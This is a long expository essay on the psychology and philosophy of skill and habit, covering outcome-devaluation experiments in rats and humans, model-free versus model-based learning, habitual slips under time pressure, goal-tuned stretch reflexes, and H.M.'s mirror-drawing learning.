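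A shopkeeper who sells boxes of twelve bottles at £7 a bottle has to work out the price of the first few boxes. After a while she says "£84" without calculating. Storing the answer has made her faster and reduced her mental load, so she can chat to the customer as she says it. It has also given her a habit in the narrow sense. If the price of a bottle rises to £8, she may say "£84" again before she can stop herself.

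Haith and Krakauer think that psychologists have often treated these three effects as signs of one underlying property, automaticity, and have studied one of them in place of the others. The three effects should appear together if practice stores a single link between a stimulus and a response, but experimenters have rarely measured all three at once to check.

Caching resembles Logan's account of automatisation, but Haith and Krakauer mean something stronger than remembering earlier occasions. Retrieving a memory takes time and can itself improve with practice, whereas a cached answer is linked so directly to its input that no search is needed.

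When an action depends on several computations, practice may store some and not others, so the three effects need not occur together. Haith and Krakauer cite an experiment by Economides and colleagues in which people made a series of choices to reach a reward. At first, a second task made it harder for them to choose in line with their goals. With practice, they could do both tasks accurately, and their choices still followed their goals. Their mental load had therefore fallen without their choices becoming habitual. Haith and Krakauer suggest that people had stored something other than the choice itself. For example, they might have stored the available options, making it easier to choose without determining what they chose. This explanation is plausible, but the experimenters did not observe what people had stored.

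The storage principle explains why people choose actions faster, but not why they carry them out more precisely. A darts player who always aims at the same spot doesn't have to choose between actions, yet her darts land closer together after a year of practice. Du and colleagues treat precision as a separate aspect of skill and say it is still unclear why it improves. The causes may include better corrections during the movement, sharper perception or less noise in the nervous system.

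### The red light

Haith and Krakauer, as well as Du and colleagues, use the example of a driver at a red light. The light gives the driver the goal of stopping, and this goal leads to pressing the brake. The example has two links, one from the stimulus to the goal and one from the goal to the response. Either link can be flexible, meaning the driver works it out afresh, or habitual, meaning practice has stored it.

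This gives four combinations. Suppose the authorities reverse the meaning of the lights, so green means stop and red means go, or the driver borrows a car with the brake and accelerator swapped. In each case she knows about the change but has to act quickly.

| Light to goal | Goal to pedal | If the lights change meaning | If the pedals change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | She follows the new rule | She finds the new brake |
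| Habitual | Flexible | She still stops at red | She finds the new brake |
| Flexible | Habitual | She follows the new rule | She tries to stop but presses the accelerator |
| Habitual | Habitual | She still stops at red | She tries to stop but presses the accelerator |

The second and third drivers each have one habit, but they make opposite mistakes. Timing their responses may not show which driver is rigid about lights and which is rigid about pedals. Suppose that each link takes 300 ms when the driver works it out and 100 ms when she has stored it. The first driver then needs 600 ms to respond, the second and third both need 400 ms, and the fourth needs 200 ms.

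The fourth driver also differs from someone who has only a direct link from the light to the pedal. If a passenger suddenly shouts "stop", the fourth driver will press the brake at once, because the shout gives her the goal of stopping and that goal triggers the response. Someone with only the direct link would have to work out what to do. Anderson's braking rule also depends on the driver's goal, but it can still lead her to press the wrong pedal.

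Haith and Krakauer cite two experiments in which one link seems to have been more habitual than another. In both, people moved through a series of states to reach a reward. Cushman and Morris found that people, like the second driver, sometimes aimed out of habit for a state that had brought high rewards in the past, but still chose flexibly how to get there. Momennejad and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Like the third driver, people could change which state they aimed for when the rewards changed, but adapted less well when they had to reach the same state by different actions.

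Actions usually involve more than two steps. In another example from Du and colleagues, a person who drinks coffee whenever they write may do so to relieve the anxiety that writing causes. The goal of relieving anxiety would then be habitual, but the person could pursue it flexibly, perhaps by going for a walk when there is no coffee. Similarly, a footballer may be inventive about where to pass but always kick with the same foot.

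### Letting go and taking over

The higher steps in an action, such as choosing a strategy, may seem to stay under cognitive control while the lower ones become automatic. Christensen and his co-authors, like Fridland, say that choosing a strategy becomes automatic only slightly or not at all. Pacherie and Mylopoulos disagree. They use Cushman and Morris's example of an experienced journalist who covers a different story every day. Her general plan of following leads and interviewing sources is habitual, but she has to think about details such as how to conduct an interview, which depends on whether she is talking to a pop star or the Pope.

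Pacherie and Mylopoulos conclude that experts can use either kind of control at any level. If the tennis player Rafael Nadal has always beaten an opponent, he can reuse the strategy that worked, but he may have to think hard about how to play a newcomer. In their view, experts are distinguished partly by knowing when to let a process run and when to take control of it, an ability they call metacontrol.

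Pacherie and Mylopoulos also think that cognitive control depends on how an expert represents a movement. They argue that practice groups the parts of a player's stroke into units within larger units, which leaves points at which the player can intervene, for example to turn an attacking shot into a drop shot at the last moment. If practice had simply joined the parts into a chain, starting the stroke would set off the rest. They cite a study in which professional ballet dancers judged which parts of a step belonged together. The professionals' groupings matched the phases of the movement and varied little between dancers, while novices' groupings had almost no such structure. The study shows that experts understand the structure of the step, but not that they use this understanding to change it midway.

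Metacontrol could bring back Ryle's regress. If it takes skill to decide when to think, and skill requires deciding when to think, an expert can never begin. Pacherie and Mylopoulos can avoid this because their account does not require a separate decision each time. They suggest that people monitor how smoothly an action is going, and that an unexpected result can prompt them to take over. For choices between actions, they propose that people weigh the likely benefit of careful planning against the effort it takes. In an experiment by Kool and colleagues, people planned more when the rewards were larger, but not in a version of the task where planning brought no extra reward. This supports the idea that people adjust how much they plan, but the experiment did not test Pacherie and Mylopoulos's expectation that experts do this better than other people.

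The word "meshing" may give the wrong idea of how the two kinds of control interact. Gearwheels mesh without changing each other's shape, so the word suggests two finished systems that merely fit together. Kimmel uses "mesh" too, but says that experts also alternate between abilities, and that these abilities shape one another. A performer's feel for a movement can influence their strategy and explicit knowledge, and these can change the feel in turn. Kimmel still treats higher thought as more than a complicated form of bodily coordination, and so keeps the idea of a mixture, but the parts of the mixture may change when they are combined.

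This complicates the red-light example. A driver who borrows a car with reversed pedals may become more cautious about amber lights because she no longer trusts her foot. In that case, changing the second link also changes the first. Experimenters can still test the links separately, but they cannot assume that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

### Does the view only move the question?

Dividing an action into steps does not by itself show whether the action is intelligent, because one can ask the same question about each step, and the same disagreements recur. Fridland sees intelligent control in what Papineau considers a reflex, and an intellectualist could say that the driver's stored link between stopping and the left pedal is knowledge about her car.

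Steps also divide into further steps. Pressing the brake involves choosing a foot and setting the force, and a driver could be rigid about the foot but flexible about the force. Because there is no obvious place to stop dividing, a defender of the view could attribute any flexibility in an action to some further step that practice has not yet automated, and then no result could count against the view.

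Du and colleagues can avoid this problem if they say in advance what the steps are and which changes will cause mistakes. The red-light example meets this condition. If a driver keeps stopping at red despite the new rule but easily copes with reversed pedals, we can predict that she will also find the right pedal when a passenger shouts. If she doesn't, the proposed division into two links is wrong. The view therefore replaces one vague question about the whole skill with several questions about its parts that experimenters can answer.

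Most of the evidence so far comes from simple tasks. Du and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks usually involve a few cues and key presses, which people learn in minutes or hours, and they compare studying skill this way to studying chess by watching people learn noughts and crosses. Experiments with a handful of states and rewards show that the links can separate, but not that a driver's skill divides in the same places.

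### How the whole can be intelligent

An action can be intelligent even if many of its steps are just stored answers. It can fit the agent's goals and circumstances because of her capacity to get things right, and no single step needs to have this capacity. A surgeon's work, for example, is intelligent although none of her muscle fibres are.

The controlled steps do not supply all the intelligence of an action, because an agent can choose her goal well and still act in a way that does not fit the situation. When the pedals have changed places, the third driver correctly decides to stop but then accelerates into the junction.

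A better answer is that a whole action is intelligent to the extent that the agent can change the steps that need changing and would notice if one of them went wrong. The third driver loses nothing by habitually pressing the left pedal to stop her own car, and the habit helps her by leaving her free to watch the traffic. Ryle made much the same point with the child who uses the multiplication table to count toes.

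On this view, an action can be intelligent in one respect and not in another. The third driver responds intelligently to changes in the lights but not to changes in the pedals. The view also makes metacontrol important, because someone who notices that a stored step has failed can slow down and work it out again. However, this noticing may be automatic, as when a driver feels the car surge forward and lifts her foot. The mixed view therefore does not imply that every intelligent action needs a deliberate part. Dreyfus could accept that skills have many components and still hold that an expert adjusts all of them without deliberation.

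### Is an automatic step a habit?

Du and colleagues claim that habit and automaticity are the same thing when the words describe single steps. They argue that in both cases practice leads a stimulus to trigger a particular response, and that researchers commonly describe automatic behaviour as hard to change. They do not claim that habits are skills, since a bad technique can become as habitual as a good one, and they think almost every skill needs some flexible steps.

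The claim fits steps that people have stored in the way Haith and Krakauer describe, because storing an answer makes a step both fast and hard to change. But practice may also make a step fast in other ways. Du and colleagues describe two people who do mental arithmetic automatically. One has automated a method for adding three-digit numbers, and the other has memorized the answers. The first person can add numbers they have never seen together but might struggle to use a different method, while the second person's memorized answers don't help when the numbers change. Both skills are automatic and inflexible in some way, so calling a step habitual is not very informative unless we also specify which changes it cannot adapt to.

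Some fast responses also adjust to what the person is doing, like the arm reflex that reversed when people held a teacup. Du and colleagues could reply that the reflex is still a fixed response because the teacup is part of the stimulus. But if we count enough of the situation as part of the stimulus, every adjustment becomes a fixed response, including a chess master's best move. "Habitual" would then no longer distinguish rigid steps from flexible ones.

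Equating habit with automaticity also hides a difference between the driver's two links. A habitual link from the light to the goal gives her a tendency to stop, and it can explain why she stopped when the rule required her to go. A habitual link from the goal to the pedal operates only once she wants to stop, so it gives her no tendency to stop, but it explains how she does it so quickly. In Douskos's terms, the first link functions as a habit, while the second looks more like part of a skill, even though practice may have stored both in the same way.

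## Does a practised action still follow the agent's goals?

A driver who stops at a red light to avoid a crash looks just like one who stops automatically at red. To tell them apart, an observer would have to make stopping pointless and see who still stops. Psychologists have used a version of this test, called outcome devaluation, since the early 1980s, first with rats and later with people. It gave the narrow sense of "habit" its experimental definition.

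### Rats that keep pressing

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. They made the food unwanted by feeding it to the rats away from the lever and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then put the rats back with the lever, which no longer produced food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing led to something nasty. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a rat should press less in this test only if it knows that pressing produces the food and takes into account how much it wants the food now.

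In an experiment published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson gave rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind for free. Rats that had become ill after eating the earned food pressed less than rats that had become ill after eating the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The rats were apparently pressing to get a particular food.

Adams then varied the amount of training in a study published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 before being made ill pressed about as often as rats that still liked the pellets. The extra practice seemed to have turned an action aimed at getting food into a response triggered by the lever and its surroundings.

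However, practice does not always have this effect. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the effect depends on how the experimenter arranges the rewards. Rats become insensitive to devaluation sooner if food becomes available after varying intervals than if it depends on the number of presses. When food arrives at intervals, pressing faster earns little extra, so the animal experiences only a loose connection between pressing and food. Rats that learn two responses for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had just been drinking it.

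Watson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gremel and Costa in which the same mice pressed a lever for the same food in two settings. In one setting their pressing depended on how much they wanted the food, and in the other it did not. The mice could therefore still act for the sake of the food, but whether they did so depended on the setting.

### Planned and stored values

A common explanation of these results uses the distinction between model-based and model-free learning, which Pavese draws on. An animal can plan (model-based), or it can rely on a stored value, a running record of how much reward the action has brought (model-free).

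Suppose that pressing a lever always pays 1. The stored value starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome, so it is 0.1 after one reward and 0.19 after two. After n rewards it is

V = 1 − 0.9^n

which gives 0.65 after 10 rewards and almost exactly 1 after 100. Now the reward becomes worthless. An agent that plans gives the lever a value of 0 at once, before touching it again. The stored value stays where it was, because nothing has yet happened to change it. It falls only as the agent presses and gets nothing worth having. After ten such presses it is still 0.23 if the agent had earned 10 rewards, and 0.35 if it had earned 100.

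This shows why devaluation does not change a stored value, but not why the amount of training matters. Devaluation leaves a stored value of 0.65 unchanged, as it does a value of 1. If rats relied on stored values from the start, even those with little training should have ignored the devaluation, but they did not. The theory also needs a rule for when an animal plans and when it uses the stored value.

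In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati and colleagues suggest that the choice between habit and planning depends on whether planning is worth the time it takes. Early in training, the lever's stored value is a poor guide, since it is 0.65 when the true value is 1. Later it is nearly correct, so planning would usually only delay the same decision. On this account, an overtrained rat goes wrong because it still relies on a stored value that was nearly correct until the experimenter changed the food.

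Kevin Miller and colleagues propose a rival model in which habits depend on repetition, not reward. Each time an agent performs an action in some situation, its tendency to repeat that action there gets stronger. If its tendency to press a lever starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 with each press, the tendency reaches about 0.65 after ten presses, even if no press is rewarded.

The models differ on what a driver will do after roadworks force her to take a slow detour for three months. The old route has the higher stored value, because it was always quicker. If her habits depend on stored values, she should go back to it when the road reopens, but if they depend on repetition, she may find herself still taking the detour because she has driven it every morning.

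Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea by varying how often people made a response separately from how much reward it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits were largely unrelated to measures based on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also describes a tendency to repeat earlier actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. These results are good evidence that repetition has its own effect, although stored values may also have one.

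In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli object that practised sequences can remain sensitive to value. They cite an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of responses. Devaluing an outcome did not affect the individual responses, but the rats performed the sequence that led to that outcome less often. The rats apparently chose between whole sequences according to what they wanted, but performed the responses within each sequence out of habit. Miller could accept this and say that planning chose the sequence, but then the experiment supports the view that an action can be habitual in its parts and still follow the agent's goals as a whole.

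The disagreement also affects how much "past intelligence", in Krakauer's phrase, a habit contains. A habit based on stored value at least reflects that the action has worked in the past, whereas a habit based on repetition preserves whatever the agent happened to repeat, including a golfer's bad grip.

### Do people behave like overtrained rats?

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the rat experiment for 32 people who had fasted for at least six hours. People could press a key as often as they liked while a pattern was on a screen. Pressing one key during one pattern earned M&Ms, and pressing another key during another pattern earned corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average. Half of the people trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the others trained for 96 minutes spread over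 three days.

Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the task for three minutes, during which no food appeared. People who had trained for one day pressed less for the food they were tired of. People who had trained for three days went on pressing for both foods at about the same rate. Tricomi and colleagues concluded that practice had made the three-day group's responses habitual in the narrow sense, as it had with the rats.

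This was the only clear result of its kind in humans when de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce another. In one of their experiments, a white shape on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, which people could prevent by pressing a pedal. Some people practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told people that this wrist was safe. Those who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal when that wrist's signal appeared. Practice also had no effect in a similar experiment with loud noises or in two repetitions of Tricomi and colleagues' experiment.

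The remaining attempt used the slips-of-action task, which Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) describe in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*. People learn to open boxes with pictures of fruit on them by pressing left or right, and each box contains a different fruit. The experimenter then crosses out some of the fruits inside, and people now lose points if they open a box that contains one of these. They have about a second to respond. Their score is the percentage they open of the boxes that still earn points, minus the percentage they open of those that lose points. Someone who makes no mistakes scores 100, and someone who opens both kinds equally often scores 0. Longer training did not lower people's scores.

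Thirty-three practice trials in one sitting is not much overtraining, so the shock experiment is weak evidence by itself. The repetitions of the original experiment are stronger evidence, especially because de Wit and colleagues used larger groups than Tricomi and colleagues did.

Four laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 300 people, after registering their analysis plan in advance. All three original researchers took part. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) found no significant effect of longer training at any site. People pressed less for the food they had eaten their fill of, whether their training had been moderate or extensive. When Pool and colleagues combined their data with the earlier studies, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive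 training. The effect was smaller after extensive training, as expected, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

People differed widely, which the averages didn't show. According to Watson and colleagues, about a third of the people in this study responded clearly to devaluation, while the rest pressed about equally for both foods. Pool and colleagues also found signs that people under little emotional stress became habitual with more training, whereas highly stressed people were already insensitive to devaluation after moderate training. If one day is enough to create a habit in many people, two more days cannot add much. But Pool and colleagues found these patterns in exploratory analyses, which can turn up differences that are due to chance.

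A simpler explanation is that some people kept pressing because they still wanted the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that nobody in these experiments had to eat what they earned during the final test. A person who was full of M&Ms might have wanted some for later, or pressed the key because there was nothing else to do. Either way, that person would be acting for a goal the experimenter had not thought of.

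Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the food with diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, people received a message that gold would now reduce their earnings. Longer training again did not significantly change how much they adjusted. This time, 71 of the 107 people clearly cut back on pressing for the devalued reward, including 40 of the 52 with more training and 31 of the 55 with less. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the gold more highly, which suggests that some had missed or misunderstood the message. The researchers found no sign of the link with stress.

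The correlation between people's ratings and their behaviour was a modest 0.32, and only 0.20 when Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the four laboratories. Incomplete devaluation therefore probably explains some of the persistence, but perhaps not all of it. Watson and colleagues warn more generally that people may also fail to respond to devaluation because they are confused or haven't learned what each response earns. So the test gives good evidence that someone is acting for an outcome, but weaker evidence of habit.

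Even the experiments that failed to find habits do not show that people formed none. Habits in daily life take weeks or months to develop, as *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes, and they develop in familiar places, with practice spread out over time. However, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites evidence that extending training from a few days to several weeks does not make people's behaviour much more habitual. Alternatively, people may form habits in these experiments but override them, because the test gives them plenty of time to think.

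### When people have to hurry

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested whether a practised response still follows a person's goals. They had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols for four days, then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. People learned the new rule easily and followed it when they could take their time. The experimenters then made them respond at a fixed moment and varied how long before that moment the symbol appeared. With roughly 300 to 600 ms to prepare, people often pressed the old key, but with more time they pressed the new one.

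People who practised for 20 days had the old response ready sooner, so they were more likely to give it by mistake when they had to hurry. But even they followed the new rule if they had enough time. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that a habit may prepare a response without starting it. If the person has time, a response that suits the new rule replaces the prepared one, and an observer can't tell there was a habit.

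*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a similar result. People switched between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Overtrained people favoured the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but hardly at all after two and a half to three seconds. Tiredness or lack of interest should have impaired those later responses too.

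Slips in everyday life can also stop at the preparation stage. Linnebank and colleagues had people put a cover of one colour on their front-door key and a cover of another colour on a useless key, then swapped the covers after three or six weeks. In a diary, people scored 1 if they hesitated over the wrong key, 2 if they picked it up and 3 if they put it in the lock. Someone who picks up the wrong key and then puts it back has made a slip and corrected it, which would not be recorded if the experiment counted only failed attempts to open the door.

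Pressing a key for a symbol is hardly a skill, since there is little to do better or worse once one knows which key to press. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2022) therefore taught people to control a cursor with both hands, using a difficult mapping between hand and cursor movements. People practised for 2, 5 or 10 days before the experimenters changed the mapping. Even those who had practised for only two days had trouble adjusting, and their hands tended to follow the old mapping. Yet they were still far from expert, and people who practised longer continued to improve.

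This is important evidence that habit and rigidity can set in while a person is still learning. People can acquire an inflexible way of controlling a movement and then spend days getting better at it.

Outcome devaluation removes a rat's reason to press by making the food unwanted. Hardwick and colleagues and the cursor study instead changed only the means. People had to use a new key or a new mapping, but they still wanted to get the answer right or reach the target. They resemble the driver whose brake and accelerator have changed places, while the rat resembles a driver for whom red no longer means stop. Goal-directed action should adjust to both kinds of change, but a person may cope with one and not the other.

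A slip might still be due to a goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, discuss a professor who walks to his usual entrance even though he knows it is closed for renovation. Some psychologists hold that goals drive all human action, and say that a leftover goal of using that entrance overrode his goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could test this claim, because its defenders can suggest another goal whenever a response persists after a goal has changed.

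They also distinguish an action that depends on a goal from one that merely agrees with it. Someone who puts on a seat belt out of habit is safer for it, but may not be doing it for safety. If they were, they would stop when the belt became dangerous, perhaps because the buckle had jammed and they might need to get out quickly. So a habit may serve a person's goals for thirty years without ever following them, in the sense of being ready to change when they do.

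### Fluent movements and flexible choices

In *Two facets of automaticity*, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty found that people with more fluent movements responded less habitually. This is the opposite of what one might expect if practice produces both fluency and rigidity. They measured fluency by signs such as speed and consistent timing, and habitual responding by outcome devaluation. The result held in five datasets from different laboratories, which covered 1,065 people in total and used different tasks and amounts of training.

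Gera and colleagues distinguish automatic selection, in which a person starts an action without deliberating about whether to act or which action to take, from automatic execution, in which they carry it out smoothly. A pianist may play a passage effortlessly but still decide each time whether to play it. In that case, her smooth playing is not evidence that she plays it out of habit.

The result does not show that practice makes anyone less habitual. Suppose that Anna and Ben practise the same task for three days:

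| | Anna's response time | Anna's slips per 100 trials | Ben's response time | Ben's slips per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 500 ms | 20 | 400 ms | 5 |
| Day 3 | 420 ms | 30 | 320 ms | 15 |

On both days Ben is faster and makes fewer slips, so a comparison between people links speed with flexibility. Ben might do better on both measures because he is more attentive or more interested in the task. But practice has made both people faster and more prone to slips. To find out what practice does, an experimenter has to measure speed and slips in the same people as they practise.

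Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025), in *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, studied 31 people over two days. A red dot appeared in one of four places, and people pressed the matching key. The dots followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. People weren't told this, and only six could reproduce the whole sequence at the end. In the test, every second run through the sequence left out one position. People made a slip if they pressed the key for the missing dot instead of the key for the dot they saw. With practice, they became faster and made more slips.

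This fits the pattern in the table, but the two studies measured different kinds of habit. Grundmann and colleagues tested whether one movement led to the next in a familiar series, in a task that kept shortening the time people had to respond. Gera and colleagues tested whether people kept working for something that had lost its value. Practice may make people more likely to rush into the next movement of a sequence without making them less sensitive to what they want.

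Gera and colleagues also found that the movements in people's habitual errors remained fluent after extensive training but were disrupted after limited training. A practised person can therefore perform the wrong action smoothly. James's absent-minded man, for example, presumably undressed without difficulty when he got ready for bed instead of dinner.

### Reflexes that follow instructions

Fast responses can also follow a person's goals, despite what the experiments with hurried responses might suggest. The arm reflexes that Krakauer calls intelligent are an example. In an experiment reported in 1956, P. H. Hammond told people beforehand either to resist a sudden pull on the forearm or to let go, and the instruction changed the muscle's response only about 50 ms after the pull. *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction* (Weinman, Arfa-Fatollahkhani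 and colleagues, 2021) describes this long-latency response as the fastest one that directly involves the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Even earlier responses can depend on what a person is about to do. In *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains*, people held one hand still while a screen showed which of four targets they would soon reach for. Before they could start, a device pushed the hand 3.5 cm. When a muscle would have to lengthen for the hand to reach the target, its reflex against being stretched tended to be weaker, which would make the reach easier. This difference appeared under every load in the long-latency reflex, but in the short-latency reflex, which comes first, it was clearest when the muscle was not carrying a load.

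As with the two-handed corrections that Fridland discusses, the goal might only set the reflex in advance. In an experiment mentioned in *Visually-updated hand state estimates modulate the proprioceptive reflex*, experimenters moved the target just as people began to reach, and the long-latency reflex increased in the direction of the new target before the voluntary response did. The new goal therefore affected a correction in a movement that had already begun.

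Adjusting a reflex still takes time. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, note that earlier studies found this adjustment before a reach only when people had more than 250 ms to prepare. The adjustment also varies from muscle to muscle. Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, found that the responses of muscles around the shoulder depended on the task, while the biceps and triceps mainly steadied the arm.

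This helps explain how a reflex can follow a goal within 50 ms when people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment could not follow a new rule within 300 ms. People waiting for a push already know where they want their hand to go, so their arm can be ready. In the experiment, people knew the new rule but didn't know which response they would need until a symbol appeared. The practised response was then ready before they had finished applying the rule.

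Like Krakauer's examples, these reflexes did not depend on weeks of practice, so they do not show whether practised responses keep this kind of flexibility.

### What the four positions gain and lose

Blind habits of the kind Ryle described do exist. The overtrained rats kept pressing for food that made them ill, and people in a hurry pressed keys they knew to be wrong. But Ryle treated blindness as a feature of some dispositions, whereas the same person behaved blindly or flexibly depending on whether they had a few hundred milliseconds more to respond. The cursor study is harder for him to explain. He took continued learning to be a mark of skill, but people's control of the cursor was already rigid while they were still learning. He could point to his remark that skills contain habits, but he never explained how a growing skill could contain a habit that hinders it.

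If habits are intelligent, practised responses should adjust when goals change. Human devaluation experiments provide some evidence that they do, because most groups pressed less for an unwanted reward even after three days of training. But Hardwick and colleagues' results suggest that the habit itself may not adjust. The old response remained ready, and a slower process replaced it when there was time. The flexibility would then belong to the person rather than the habit, as when a smoker does not smoke at a funeral.

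Cappuccio's stronger claim, that control by knowledge excludes control by habit, faces a further difficulty. People who read that gold would now cost them money changed a practised response at once. He could answer that pressing a key is not a skill in his sense, because it does not matter how one presses it, but then he could not use most of these experiments to support his claim.

The effect of that one sentence about gold fits intellectualism, since a newly learned fact changed what people did. The hurried responses are harder for intellectualists to explain. People knew which key was now correct and still pressed the old one, so knowing what to do was not enough to guide the action. Knowledge can't explain the old response either, because the old key was no longer correct and nobody can know something false. Pavese can call the response a mere habit and say that people regain agentive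 control when they have more time. She would then have to accept that practice can leave a person with control over an action at one speed but not at another.

The view that skills mix automatic and controlled parts fits these results best. It allows for rats that choose flexibly between sequences of inflexible responses, and for people whose movements are fluent but whose choices still follow their goals. It also explains why swapping two keys and spoiling a reward can give different results, since they test different links. The reflexes are a problem for one version of this view, the claim by Du and colleagues that an automatic step is simply a habit. When a person's movement turns towards a new target before they can respond voluntarily, the correction is automatic by most standards, but it follows their current goal.

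## What amnesia and apraxia show about procedural memory

If skill depends on knowledge of facts, someone who cannot store new facts should have great trouble learning a new skill. The amnesic patient H.M. seemed to be a counterexample, because he learned to draw while looking in a mirror. His case is one of the main reasons textbooks assign skills to procedural memory and treat them as independent of knowledge. People with apraxia have almost the opposite problem. They may understand exactly which gesture someone is asking for and still be unable to make it.

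### H.M.'s mirror drawing

To treat H.M.'s epilepsy, surgeons removed tissue from the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he forgot new events soon after they happened. In a study published in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star with a pencil while he could see his arm only in a mirror. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* describes the usual version of this task, in which the star has a double outline and the tester records how long people take and how often their line crosses an edge. Changing direction is especially hard, because the movement that would normally bring the pencil back between the lines may take it further away.

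H.M. improved over three days, though on each day he did not remember having done the task, and it did not even feel familiar. Huberdeau (2017), in *Empirical Studies on the Computational and Cognitive Mechanisms of Human Learning*, notes that other amnesic patients have learned to read mirror-reversed words and to follow a moving target.

Many psychologists have drawn a conclusion about skill in general from such cases:

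1. H.M. got better at mirror drawing and stayed better from one day to the next, so he acquired a skill.
2. He kept no knowledge of the task from one day to the next.
3. Therefore a person can acquire and keep a skill without keeping any knowledge of the activity.
4. Therefore skills belong to a memory system that is independent of knowledge of facts.

The last step does not follow from the third, because H.M. may have needed knowledge while he was practising, even if he later lost it. The second step is also open to doubt, because people with severe amnesia sometimes keep more than one might expect. Tsay, Kim and colleagues write in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* that even severely amnesic people can report fragments of a repeating series of signals after responding to it.

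A single memory system could also explain amnesia. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* discusses the idea that this system learns slowly in amnesic people. Suppose that each exposure closes 5% of the gap between what someone can do and perfect performance. They would learn only 5% of a fact they heard once, but after practising a movement 60 times they would have closed about 95% of the gap. This could explain H.M., but not why people with Parkinson's disease tend to show the opposite pattern. Huberdeau reports that their memory for facts and events is fairly normal, while they have trouble learning new habits. It therefore seems likely that there is more than one kind of memory, but not that each skill depends on only one of them.

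### What H.M. was told, and what he kept

Stanley and Krakauer reject the first step and deny that H.M. acquired a skill. He received spoken instructions every time he did the task, and he used them, though he later forgot doing so. Someone who has a skill does not need this kind of help. They point out that a tennis match would go badly if one player needed constant reminders of what a racket is and what the point of the game is. In their view, H.M. kept mainly motor acuity rather than knowledge.

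H.M. needed the knowledge in the instructions to begin, but the instructions can't explain why he improved. He presumably heard much the same ones on the third day as on the first, so the improvement must have come from something he had kept. It also seems too strict to say he had no skill. Suppose an amnesic woman has to be told every morning what a piano is for, but plays a little better than the day before. She has lost something that other pianists have, but most people would say she is getting more skilled.

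Shumita Roy and Norman Park separated the two parts in a 2010 study. They taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess from their shape. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but Stanley and Krakauer stress that this happened only because the experimenters explained the tools again every day. Huberdeau adds that the patients, unlike healthy people, could not recall what a tool was for or how to grasp it. But once someone placed their hand on it correctly, they could use it normally.

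This result supports Stanley and Krakauer's claim that using a tool takes knowledge as well as practised movement. It fits less well with their claim that the rest of the skill is acuity, because a patient who makes the right movement once their hand is in position has kept some ability to select the movement as well as to make it precisely.

Stanley and Krakauer also expect healthy people to become better than amnesic patients if both keep practising. A healthy person may notice that a certain posture helps and use it again the next day, whereas an amnesic patient would have to rediscover it. On this view, people can make some progress without knowledge, but they need it to become very good at something.

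### Mirror drawing without a mirror

Recent experiments suggest that people can't learn mirror drawing by making their movements more precise, which they should be able to do if H.M. kept only acuity. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, had twelve healthy people reach for targets for an hour a day on five days. People could not see their hand, but a cursor showed its position as if in a mirror. To get the cursor to a target, they had to reach 45° away from it. Before each reach, they tapped a touchscreen to show where they would aim. If someone aimed 40° away from the target and their hand went 45° away, Wilterson and Taylor counted the extra 5° as learning the person was unaware of.

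On the first day, people's hands went 48.5° away from the target on average, and deliberate aiming accounted for 40.5° of this. On the last day, aiming accounted for 43.6° of the 45.7°, or about 95%. The small remainder was not reliably different from zero.

The unaware part of learning helps little here because it corrects errors in the wrong direction. Suppose the cursor lands 5° to the right of the target. Normally, shifting the hand 5° to the left removes the error. In a mirror task, moving the hand to the left sends the cursor further to the right, so the same correction doubles the error to 10°. Wilterson and Taylor's results suggest that people's movements at first adapt in the wrong direction, and that practice gradually suppresses this adaptation.

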